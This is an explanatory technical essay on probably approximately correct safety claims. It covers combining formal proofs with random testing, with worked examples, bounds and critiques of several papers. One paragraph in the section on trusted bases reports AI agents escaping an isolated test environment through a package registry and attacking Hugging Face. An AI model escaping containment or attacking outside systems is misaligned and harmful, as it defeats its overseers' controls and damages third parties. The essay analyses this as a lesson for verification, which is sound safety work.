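# Probably Approximately Correct Safety Guarantees from Formal Verification and Testing Together

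## What does a probably approximately correct safety claim say?

A probably approximately correct (PAC) safety claim is a statement about how often a system fails, supported by a random sample of tests. It takes the form "with confidence 1−δ, the probability of failure in use is at most ε". Researchers have made such claims about ordinary software, neural networks that detect objects in images, and the compilers that turn those networks into code for a particular chip. For most of these systems, nobody can prove that failures never happen, or work out how often they will happen from a record of passed tests alone.

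Formal verification and falsification can both support a safety claim. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually by machine, that a model of a system meets a stated property on every input in a stated set. Falsification searches for an input on which the system violates the property.

A small example shows the difference. A warehouse cart drives at up to 3 metres per second, and its controller applies the brakes when an obstacle is 3 metres ahead. The safety property is that the cart stops before it touches the obstacle. The brakes take 0.1 seconds to act, and the cart then slows at a constant rate a that depends on the floor. From speed v it needs this distance to stop:

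stopping distance = 0.1v + v²/(2a)

An input is one approach to an obstacle, described by v and a.

### Proof and search

The first case is dry floors, where a is at least 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance grows with v and shrinks as a grows, so the worst case on a dry floor is v = 3 and a = 2. There the cart needs 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 metres, which is less than 3. This one calculation covers all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and dry floor. Verification tools do the same kind of work on much harder formulas.

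The proof covers only the stated set. On a wet floor with a = 1.5, a cart at full speed needs 3.3 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. This does not contradict the proof, because a = 1.5 is outside the set. The proof also covers only what the model includes. The formula has no term for a sensor that reports the obstacle too late, so the proof does not rule out a collision caused by a late report.

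Computing time and memory also limit verification. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, studied YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. They point out that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. They report that for a network of YOLO's size, even a basic technique that tracks the range of possible values through the layers may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

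Falsification needs only the ability to run the system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) describes the usual methods. Random search tries randomly drawn inputs until one causes a failure. An optimiser measures how close each run came to failing (for the cart, 3 metres minus the stopping distance) and moves towards inputs with a smaller margin. It would reach the fast cart on the wet floor in a few steps. That input is a counterexample, and a single counterexample proves that the system can fail, however it was found.

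A search that finds nothing proves much less. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that he allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, since trying every input is a proof. That exception doesn't cover the cart, which has infinitely many possible inputs.

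Random tests can still support a claim about how often failures occur if the testers sample situations in the proportions that the cart will meet at work. Tests chosen by an optimiser can't support that claim in the same way, because the optimiser picks situations where failure looks likely, and even a thousand passes there don't directly measure how often the cart will fail at work.

### Failure probability, tolerance and confidence

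The failure probability p is the chance that one input drawn from the deployment distribution leads to a violation of the safety property. The deployment distribution D gives the relative frequency of each input in use. For a finite list of inputs,

p = Σ D(x) · 1[the system fails on x],

where the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, use this sum for the errors of a classifier and equate it with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. If one approach in 5,000 combines high speed with a wet floor, and only those approaches end in a collision, the cart has p = 0.0002. The number counts failures without weighing them. A scratched box and a crushed foot count the same unless the safety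 property separates them.

The tolerance ε is the largest failure probability that the claim allows. The other parameter, δ, bounds the chance that the test sample is misleading, and 1−δ is the confidence. Liu and colleagues compare three kinds of statement. Formal verification checks whether the property holds for every input in a set. Probabilistic verification checks whether it holds with probability at least 1−ε. PAC verification checks for the same probability, but only with confidence 1−δ, because the verifier relies on a sample that could be unrepresentative.

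Notation varies between papers, sometimes in ways that could lead a reader to misread a guarantee. Liu and colleagues write α and β for ε and δ. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) uses δ for the confidence itself, so its δ of 0.95 is a δ of 0.05 in the more common notation.

The form of the claim comes from machine learning theory. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked when a computer can learn to recognise a concept from examples. With probability at least 1−1/h, the learned program had to recognise all but a fraction 1/h of the concept's examples, weighted by how often each occurs in nature. Valiant used h for both limits for simplicity, but remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Those two parameters are ε and δ. He assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution, but he did require the learner's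 examples to come from the same distribution that later determined its error. Every PAC safety claim inherits that condition.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the testers draw n inputs independently from the deployment distribution and the system passes on all of them. How large could p still be?

A system with failure probability p passes one test with probability 1−p and passes n independent tests with probability (1−p)ⁿ. If p is greater than ε, that chance is below (1−ε)ⁿ. The testers therefore pick n large enough that

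(1−ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε).

A system whose failure probability exceeds ε now has at most a δ chance of passing every test. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the claim needs 2,995 tests without a failure. Solving the same inequality for ε gives the zero-failure bound, 1−δ^(1/n), which is slightly less than ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and medical statisticians call the result the rule of three. If none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n.

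The number of tests without a failure that each claim needs is as follows.

| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% little more than doubles the amount of testing required, while each tenfold cut in the tolerance ε multiplies it by ten. This scaling with ε is why very small failure probabilities are so hard to demonstrate by testing.

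The entry 459 already follows from a definition in Valiant's paper. He defined a function that gives the number of independent trials needed to make it nearly certain that an event of probability at least 1/h will occur a given number of times. For one occurrence and h = 100, its value is 459. When the event is a failure, this is the zero-failure bound with ε and δ both equal to 0.01.

In *MCPA*, Böhme (2019) applied the bound to software under the name "(ε, δ)-approximate software verification" and listed its assumptions. Each run must end, and any violation must be visible when it happens. The runs must be independent and identically distributed, and they must represent the runs that the claim is about. If a cart's brakes wear out during testing, its runs are not identically distributed, because the brakes are weaker in later runs than in earlier ones.

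The arithmetic also assumes one fixed system, chosen before the tests. A learner picks its program after seeing the data, so for a choice among H candidates Böhme gives the higher limit ln(H/δ)/n in place of ln(1/δ)/n. If engineers run 1,000 versions of the cart's controller on the same inputs and keep one that passes them all, a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 9,900 tests. Using fresh tests for each new version does not entirely remove the problem. If a team submits twenty bad versions in turn, each with p just above 0.001, and runs 2,995 new tests on each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them passes.

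### Three meanings of "complete"

A verifier is sound if it answers "safe" only when the property holds. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) pairs soundness with precision, which means that the verifier answers "unsafe" only when the property fails. Of the two, soundness is the one essential for safety. The term "completeness" is less settled, and safety reports use it in at least three senses.

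In formal verification, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls such a result a Boolean guarantee. Many practical verifiers are sound but not complete, because they replace the exact formula with a cautious approximation. If a verifier overestimated every stopping distance by half a metre, it would put the worst dry-floor case at 3.05 metres and fail to prove a true property. It would not find a counterexample either, because none exists.

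Testers call a set of tests complete when it covers every possible input. This is Dijkstra's exception, and it applies to functions with few enough inputs to try them all. No set of tests can be complete for a cart whose speed varies continuously.

A sampling procedure has PAC-style completeness if it detects, with probability at least 1−δ, any system whose failure probability exceeds ε. The 2,995 tests meet this definition for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. The guarantee doesn't cover systems that fail less often than ε. The tests may also miss any particular failing input, and usually will if it is rare.

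Detecting nearly every bad system is the same condition as rarely accepting a bad system, so a paper can reasonably call it either completeness of detection or soundness of acceptance. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (2021) uses the term soundness. It defines a verification algorithm as probably approximately sound when, with probability at least 1−δ over the samples, a program that the algorithm accepts is approximately correct.

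Under either name, the condition is too weak on its own. A procedure that rejects every system without testing detects all the bad ones with probability 1, but it is useless because it also rejects every good one. A claim about a test procedure must therefore include the chance that a good system passes.

A system that meets the requirement can still fail the zero-failure test. The cart with p = 0.0002 has a fifth of the failure probability that the tolerance allows, but it has only about a 55% chance (0.9998²⁹⁹⁵) of passing all 2,995 tests. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a failure probability of about 0.000017, or about 1/58 of the tolerance.

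Running more tests can make the procedure fairer. If the testers plan to accept up to one failure, they need about 4,740 tests to keep the same ε and δ, and the cart with p = 0.0002 then passes about 75% of the time. They must decide this before testing starts, because a team that plans for zero failures, sees one, and then keeps testing until the results look acceptable has given itself extra chances to pass, and the original δ no longer holds.

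In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address both problems with a procedure that checks results as they arrive. They use it to test how often a compiled neural network fails to match the original's prediction on slightly perturbed inputs. The procedure accepts when the evidence puts the failure probability at or below a threshold, rejects when the evidence puts it above the threshold plus a margin, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections have separate error limits, and the statistics account for the repeated checks. Of 840 verdicts at a threshold of 0.001, 817 were acceptances, 4 were rejections and 19 were inconclusive.

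A procedure that always answered "inconclusive" would satisfy both error limits, and Li and colleagues state that their guarantee sets no minimum on how often their procedure reaches a verdict. Only its record of reaching a verdict in 821 of 840 checks shows that it was useful on these networks.

### What the confidence refers to

In the frequentist statistics behind the claim "95% confidence that p is at most 0.001", p is a fixed, unknown number, and only the draw of the tests is random. The parameter δ, here 5%, limits how often the tests would pass a system whose p exceeds 0.001 if the testers repeated the whole campaign many times. The claim does not mean that this cart has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Li and colleagues likewise describe their own limits as frequentist guarantees, not as probabilities that an individual verdict is correct.

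The gap between the two readings can be large. Suppose a workshop submits 1,000 cart designs, of which 900 are good, with p = 0.0002, and 100 are bad, with p just above 0.001. About 495 good designs and 5 bad ones pass the 2,995 tests, so 1% of the designs that pass are bad. If a careless workshop submits 100 good designs and 900 bad ones to the same test, with the same δ of 5%, about 55 good designs and 45 bad ones pass, so 45% of the carts with a certificate are bad.

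If none of the 86.4 billion requests Netflix receives in a day exposes a security flaw, then, with 99% confidence, the share of requests that would expose one is below 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Böhme describes this number as a bound on the probability that an unexposed flaw exists, a mistake that even careful authors make. A flaw that one request in a trillion triggers could exist, and a day's requests would most likely not trigger it.

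Bayesian statistics does give a probability that this particular system is unsafe, but it requires a prior, which is a distribution that expresses what the assessor believed about p before the tests. The method treats p as uncertain and updates the prior on the test results. In the workshops, the shares of good and bad designs served as the prior, and the figures of 1% and 45% are Bayesian probabilities.

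One common choice is the uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n passes it gives

P(p ≤ ε | n passes) = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

For 2,995 passes and ε = 0.001, this is 95.0%, almost exactly the frequentist confidence. The expected chance of failure on the next use is 1/(n+2), or about 0.00033. Böhme reports the complementary probability that the property holds, (n+1)/(n+2), and credits it to Laplace, who used it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

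The confusion probably persists largely because the two 95% figures nearly match. That near-match depends entirely on the uniform prior, which is an odd belief about an engineered product because it assigns, before any test, a 50% chance that the cart fails on more than half of its approaches. An assessor who knew that 900 of the careless workshop's 1,000 designs were bad would start with a 90% chance that the cart is bad, and after the same 2,995 passes would still put that chance at 45%.

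## How do a proof and a set of tests combine into one bound?

The 2,995 tests of the warehouse cart did not use the proof about dry floors. If the cart mostly works on dry floors, most of those tests took place there and rechecked what the proof had already shown. Engineers with both a proof and tests can make a stronger claim from the same number of tests, but usually only if they change where they test.

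### Three regions and one inequality

The verified region V contains the inputs the proof covers. The tested region T contains inputs the proof doesn't cover but the testers can sample. The outside region O contains everything else. For the cart, V could be dry floors, T could be wet floors that the testers can reproduce in a hall, and O could be conditions they can't reproduce, such as spilled oil on a ramp.

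Each input belongs to exactly one region, so the failure probability is a sum:

p = P(V)·p_V + P(T)·p_T + P(O)·p_O

P(V) is the probability that an input encountered in use falls in V, and p_V is the probability that an input from V leads to a failure. The other symbols are defined the same way.

The proof makes p_V zero, so the first term disappears. The tests give an upper limit u on p_T, with confidence 1−δ. Nothing measures p_O, so the engineers need a number η, the outside mass, that is at least as large as P(O)·p_O. P(O) itself is a safe choice for η, because p_O can't be more than 1. This gives

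p ≤ P(T)·u + η, with confidence 1−δ.

If n tests in T all pass, u is the zero-failure bound, about ln(1/δ)/n.

The inequality needs five assumptions:

1. The proof holds of the real system as well as of the model. If late sensor reports cause collisions on dry floors, p_V is not zero.
2. Whoever judges the tests recognises every failure in T.
3. The tests in T are independent draws from the deployment distribution restricted to T. Wet-floor tests at walking pace don't qualify if carts in use often arrive at full speed.
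4. The engineers know P(T), or have an upper bound on it.
5. They can justify η with separate evidence, because the proof and the tests contain no information about O.

The engineers must also define the regions before they see any test results. Suppose a test on a very slick floor fails, and they then move slick floors from T to O. All the remaining tests in T have passed, but only because the engineers removed the one that failed.

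Satisfying the fourth assumption usually uses up some confidence. Suppose 990 of a random sample of 10,000 logged approaches at the warehouse fall in T. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, then gives an upper limit of about 0.106 on P(T) at 99% confidence. The limit from the logs could be wrong with probability up to 0.01 and the limit from the tests with probability up to δ, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.01 + δ. To keep 95% confidence overall, the testers can use a δ of at most 0.04. With 3,000 clean tests in T, this raises the term P(T)·u only from 0.000099 to 0.000114. A verifier whose guarantee is only probabilistic uses up part of δ in the same way.

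### Where to run the tests

Suppose that P(V) = 0.9, P(T) = 0.099 and P(O) = 0.001, and the engineers take η = 0.001. The testers run 3,000 tests inside T, and all pass. At δ = 0.05, the zero-failure bound on p_T is about 0.001, and multiplying it by P(T) gives about 0.0001. Adding η gives a total of about 0.0011, of which η makes up about 91%.

More testing in T would barely lower this total. A million clean tests there would bring it from 0.00110 to 0.00100. Getting a much smaller number requires extending the proof or the test hall to cover more of the outside region, or finding evidence that failures there are rare.

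If the testers instead draw the 3,000 tests from V and T together, in the proportions of ordinary use, only about 297 fall in T. The zero-failure bound on p_T is then about ten times larger, and the proof no longer gives an advantage.

| Plan for 3,000 clean tests | Tests in T | Bound without η | Total with η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of V, all tests inside T | 3,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Proof of V, tests drawn from V and T together | about 297 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
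| No proof, tests drawn from V and T together | about 297 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |

The last two rows agree because P(T) cancels. With n tests drawn from the whole distribution, about n·P(T) of them fall in T, and

P(T) · ln(1/δ) / (n·P(T)) = ln(1/δ)/n,

which is the bound for n clean tests with no proof at all. The proof improves the zero-failure bound only if the testers move their tests to the inputs that it leaves open. Tests in V can still expose a mistake in the proof, but they add nothing to this bound.

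Testing only inside T takes fewer tests and does not make a good system more likely to fail them. To show that failures in T contribute at most 0.001 to p, the testers need 296 clean tests inside T, about a tenth of the 2,995 they would need over all inputs. The cart with p = 0.0002, whose failures all happen on wet floors, has a 55% chance of passing either set of tests. It would have only a 0.2% chance of passing 3,000 tests inside T. It should fail those tests, because they are meant to show that failures in T contribute at most 0.0001 to p, and the cart's wet-floor failures contribute twice as much.

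Moving the tests saves work only when choosing an input takes less work than running it. In a simulator, the testers can draw a speed and a floor, discard the draw if it falls in V, and run the rest. They need about 30,000 draws to get 3,000 tests in T, but the discarded draws take almost no time. A warehouse that collects its evidence by logging real work must wait for about 30,000 approaches to see 3,000 on wet floors, and 30,000 failure-free approaches would support a bound of 0.0001 even without a proof.

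### A theorem for many regions

In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) prove a general form of this result for computer programs. They estimate a program's reliability μ, which is 1−p. Their method divides the inputs into many regions and keeps subdividing them as it runs. It can settle a region with a solver (a tool that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution), run the program on random inputs from the region, or leave the region alone.

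The theorem has three conditions. If the method marks a region as proved, the program must really behave the same way, safe or unsafe, on every input there. The estimated probabilities of the regions must add up to 1, with a total error of at most β. Each sampled region must have a confidence interval that holds at every sample size at once, with an error chance of δ/K, where K is a limit on the number of regions that the engineers set in advance. Then, with probability at least 1−δ and whenever the method stops,

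|estimate of μ − μ| ≤ ε_stat + W_open + β.

The method computes ε_stat by multiplying the half-width of each sampled region's interval by the region's probability and adding up the results. W_open is the total probability of the regions that the method has neither proved nor sampled. In the cart example, ε_stat replaces the statistical margin in P(T)·u, and W_open is η when we make the safe choice η = P(O). The theorem bounds the reliability from both sides, unlike the cart's inequality, which bounds p only from above.

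The intervals must meet a stricter condition than they did for the cart, because the method uses its results to decide where to sample next. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the sample size is chosen in advance.

Ray and Thakkar illustrate the method with a small monitoring program whose input x is usually a small number. The program always returns "safe" when x is below 50, and a fault can occur only above that. One call to the solver proves the result for x below 50, which covers 99.43% of the probability. The solver can't decide the remaining 0.57%, because the condition there involves arithmetic it can't handle, so the method tests only inputs sampled from that part. Each of these tests is about 175 times as informative as a test on an input drawn from the full distribution.

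For a tolerance of one in a billion at δ = 0.05, Ray and Thakkar calculate that sampling alone needs about 3 billion clean runs. If a proof covers everything except a region of probability w, the number falls to 3w/10⁻⁹, or 3 million runs for w = 0.001. If w is below one in a billion, no tests are necessary. The calculation assumes that the engineers know the input distribution exactly and that no outside region exists. In practice, η would also have to be below one in a billion, and evidence for that is hard to find.

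The experiments compared three strategies on 126 programs from a software verification competition, with up to 2,000 runs for each program. The combined method gave an exact answer for 59 programs, proof alone for 51 and sampling alone for none. But sampling alone had the smallest median half-width, at 0.0005, compared with 0.0030 for the combined method and 0.043 for proof alone. Part of the difference arises because the sampling strategy used a standard approximation for a fixed number of runs, while the combined method used wider intervals that remain valid when the results are checked repeatedly during sampling.

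The choice of programs also favours proof. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs and removed 158 that used features their tool can't handle, 84 that crashed during analysis and 147 that ran out of time, along with 86 that take no input. The competition doesn't specify how often each input occurs in use, so they assumed a distribution in which small numbers are common. All the input sets were small enough for a computer to try every input, which would have given the exact failure probability without statistics.

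The idea of combining the two kinds of evidence is older than the theorem above. *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* describes its method as the first to combine statistical testing with static analysis, which reasons about a program without running it. Engineers often know only the range of an input, not the probabilities of the values within it. The method addresses this difficulty, which the theorem above assumes does not arise.

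### When some of the tests fail

The zero-failure bound no longer applies once a test fails. Many papers then use Hoeffding's inequality. If a share f of n tests fails, it gives the upper limit

f + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With this formula, a proof helps even if the testers don't move their tests. Suppose they draw n tests from all inputs and about n·P(T) of them land in T. The margin above the observed failure rate becomes

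P(T)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n·P(T))) = √P(T) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

so it shrinks by a factor of √P(T). For P(T) = 0.1, the new margin is about a third of the old one.

Most of this gain comes from a weakness in Hoeffding's inequality. Its margin is wide enough for a failure rate of one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. The proof shows that failures can't be that common, but a low failure rate in the tests is already good evidence of this, and the Clopper–Pearson limit, a sharper formula, can use that evidence.

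Suppose P(V) = 0.9 and P(T) = 0.1, with no outside region, and the system fails on 10% of the inputs in T, so p = 0.01. If the tests fail at exactly the expected rate, the upper limits at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Formula | 3,000 tests on all inputs, no proof | Same tests, with the proof | 3,000 tests inside T, with the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0323 | 0.0171 | 0.0122 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0135 | 0.0133 | 0.0109 |

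The proof appears to cut the limit almost in half when the limit is calculated with Hoeffding's formula, but lowers it by about 2% with the Clopper–Pearson formula. To get a substantial benefit with Clopper–Pearson, the testers again have to move their tests into T.

This comparison matters for Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, who proposed to sharpen PAC bounds for neural networks with the results of verification. They consider a fixed network, m random test points, and a region of probability q on which a verifier has shown that the network makes no errors. Their starting point is Hoeffding's inequality. Their main theorem replaces its margin with a smaller one:

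B = √( ½ · ln( [ (1−q) + √((1−q)² + 4qδ^(1/m)) ] / (2δ^(1/m)) ) ).

When m is reasonably large, B is close to the Hoeffding margin divided by √(1+q), so the improvement is modest. If the verifier covers 90% of the probability, B is about 73% of the Hoeffding margin, whereas the calculation above gives 32%. Even at q = 1, where the proof covers everything and the error is certainly zero, B is 71% of that margin. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge this last weakness and attribute it to the inequalities they used to reach a closed formula.

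The theorem gains little in practice. If 5 of 100 tests fail, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability at 0.172 with 95% confidence. The theorem lowers that bound to 0.139 if a proof covers 90% of the inputs, but the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a tighter bound of 0.102 with no proof.

The theorem's derivation also contains an error. It sums, over the test points, the difference between the network's true error rate and its error on each point. For points in the verified region, it drops this difference as if it were zero. The network's error on those points is zero, but its true error rate usually isn't, so the difference usually isn't zero either.

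The mistake can make the claimed confidence false. Suppose the verified region has probability 0.5 and the network is wrong on every input outside it, so that its true error rate is 0.5. With 100 tests and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem implies that the true error rate has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the stated limit, but the actual chance is about 6.3 in a million. The discrepancy is much larger for a second theorem, which keeps the original margin but assigns it higher confidence. In the same example with δ = 0.05 and an observed error rate of 0.37, it puts the chance of exceeding the limit below one in a billion, but the actual chance of a misleading sample is 0.6%.

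Walker and Lomuscio evaluated their formulas for 100 tests with an observed error rate of 0.05, but did not verify a network. They found that a verified region with a probability of about 0.21 halves the chance of error δ. At a fixed confidence, the same region narrows the margin by only about 11%. They also overstate how many more tests it would take to halve the margin. Their table lists 4,300%, but the correct figure is 300%, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests.

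The proposal to use verified regions in a statistical bound is sound, and the three-region inequality does so without these errors. But for this inequality, testers must sample T separately, which the 2024 theorems don't cover.

### Bounding the probability from both sides

Some methods use proof to estimate the failure probability. They split the input space into many pieces and try to prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the engineers know the probability of each piece, the total probability of the safe pieces is a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe pieces is an upper limit. The gap between the limits is the total probability of the pieces the verifier couldn't decide. With exact probabilities and a sound verifier, these limits hold without any δ.

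*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks whose inputs carry Gaussian noise. It divides the input space into boxes, because a simple formula gives the probability that a Gaussian input falls in a box. Equal boxes would waste effort on areas that are safe throughout, so the algorithm first runs the network on random inputs and keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the border between safe and unsafe. It then uses a regression tree to choose cuts that separate safe samples from unsafe ones. A verifier checks each resulting box, and the algorithm keeps splitting whichever undecided box has the highest probability. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample makes the method slower but can't make the bounds wrong.

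They tested the method on nine networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. For one network, it proved in 47 seconds that the probability of safe behaviour is at least 0.9847. For another, it placed the probability between 0.923 and 0.972, which proves that the network behaves unsafely on at least 2.8% of inputs. A simpler method that always halves the longest side of a box didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine.

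These networks are small and the limits are fairly loose. A tester could show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.0153 by running a network 195 times without a failure, which would take a computer a fraction of a second at this size. The proof gives certainty instead of 95% confidence. On a controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs instead of five, the largest gap was 0.65, which leaves the probability of safe behaviour almost unknown.

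Testers can narrow such a gap by treating the undecided boxes as the region T. For the first ACAS Xu network, the boxes have a total probability of about 0.0153. If testers drew 3,000 random inputs from the boxes and every one passed, the three-region inequality would limit the boxes' contribution to 0.000015 at 95% confidence. The algorithm also leaves out the far tails of the Gaussian distribution, which have a probability of up to about 0.00001, so η would have to cover them. The total would be about 0.000025, roughly 600 times smaller than the limit from proof alone. If some of the inputs failed, the testers could estimate how much of the undecided part is unsafe.

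Splitting the input space becomes impractical when a network has hundreds of inputs, as image classifiers do. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split on the network's internal units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with zero. Each split separates the inputs that make a chosen unit's value negative from those that don't. Within each branch that unit is linear, so the verifier can compute tighter limits on the output. The algorithm adds up the limits on the probability of safe behaviour over all branches, and keeps splitting until the totals are tight enough to determine whether that probability is high enough. Wang and Tsiotras prove that, for ReLU networks with exact probabilities, the algorithm always finishes with a correct answer.

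Their experiments checked whether a network keeps its correct answer with probability at least 0.95 when small Gaussian noise disturbs one image. Each check had a time limit of 120 seconds. The table compares some of their results with those for the boxes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Method and task | Inputs | Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
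| Boxes, ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 units | gap of 0.015 to 0.076 | 47 to 386 s |
| Boxes, rocket lander | 9 | 5 hidden layers of 20 units | gap of 0.08 to 0.65 | 13 to 34 s |
| BaB-prob, MNIST | 784 | 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 100% of questions answered | 0.25 s on average |
| BaB-prob, MNIST | 784 | 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 57% answered | 65 s on average |
| BaB-prob, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 33% answered | 85 s on average |

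The BaB-prob rows for MNIST come from a version that splits the units layer by layer, and the CIFAR-10 row from one that chooses units by their likely effect on the output. A competing tool that splits the input space resolved none of the questions in the last row, but on ACAS Xu it resolved 92%, compared with 48% for BaB-prob. The better way to split therefore depends largely on the number of inputs.

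The answers from BaB-prob are also less certain than its theory suggests. Exact probabilities take too long to compute for images, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by random sampling and report confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. This makes each answer a PAC claim. A tester who adds random noise to the image 180 times and sees no wrong answer can make the same claim at the same confidence without analysing the network, though more runs are needed if the true probability of a correct answer is close to 0.95. The claim also covers only noise around a single image, not the photographs the network will process in use.

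A third approach produces a list of safe regions. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, addresses two related problems: counting the inputs on which a network is unsafe, and enumerating the regions where it is safe. Exact counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification, which only has to determine whether the count is zero. The thesis therefore develops approximate methods with probabilistic guarantees.

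Regions of this kind need care in the three-region inequality. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes one such guarantee, which goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks. It uses a random sample to find a range that, with a chosen confidence, contains the network's output for all but a small fraction of the inputs. If engineers call a region "safe" on that basis, up to that fraction of it may still be unsafe. Suppose the fraction is 0.5% and the cart's V, which has probability 0.9, consists of such regions. Then P(V)·p_V, which a full proof would make zero, could be as large as 0.0045, about four times the entire bound of 0.0011 from the worked example.

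## What if the proof itself may be wrong?

The three-region bound sets p_V to zero because it assumes the proof holds for the real cart. Even when every step of the calculation is correct, that assumption fails if there is an error in the stopping-distance formula, the figure for brake delay, or the code that turns a braking decision into a signal.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the real system, but that the proof doesn't establish. It usually has four parts:

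- the specification, which states the safety property in formal terms
- the model of the system and its surroundings
- the proof tool and the logic it uses
- the unverified code that connects the verified part to sensors, networks and disks

Specifications can be wrong even in carefully engineered systems. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 lost two engines because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace the emergency to the rule for choosing which of two fuel computers should control the pumps. The rule gave control to the "healthier" computer, which could not send its commands. Another computer ignored a separate low-fuel alarm because it was required to do so unless both fuel computers had failed. A proof that the software met its requirements would not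 have prevented the emergency.

In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that the environment's designers had treated its package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the real registry could also send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe. A proof based on the designers' understanding of the registry could have been valid without preventing the escape, because it would have left out the registry's ability to send those requests.

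### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and file systems.

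| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Unverified connecting code | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |

Several of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the network. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.

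Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. The proofs seem to have worked well where they applied. All 16 bugs they found were at the edges of the verified part, in components that typically have only a few hundred lines of code. The study did not look for bugs in the operating systems, the core verifiers or the hardware, so the true number may be higher.

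They also built a testing toolkit that focuses on these edges and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They already knew about these bugs when they designed it, so it would probably do less well on a new system. Still, the result weakens the case for running every test in T. A request that arrives in pieces may well be an input that the proof covers, and testers who never sample V will not see the crash.

### Errors in the verifier

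Arithmetic is a particular problem for neural network verifiers. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common format of about 16 digits, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, but subtracting first, as in (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, gives 1. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic, or adds in a different order from the deployed chip, can therefore prove a property that the deployed network violates.

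Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this happens in practice. They gave an efficient way to find inputs that contradict a complete verifier's results on a network that others had already trained. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong answers.

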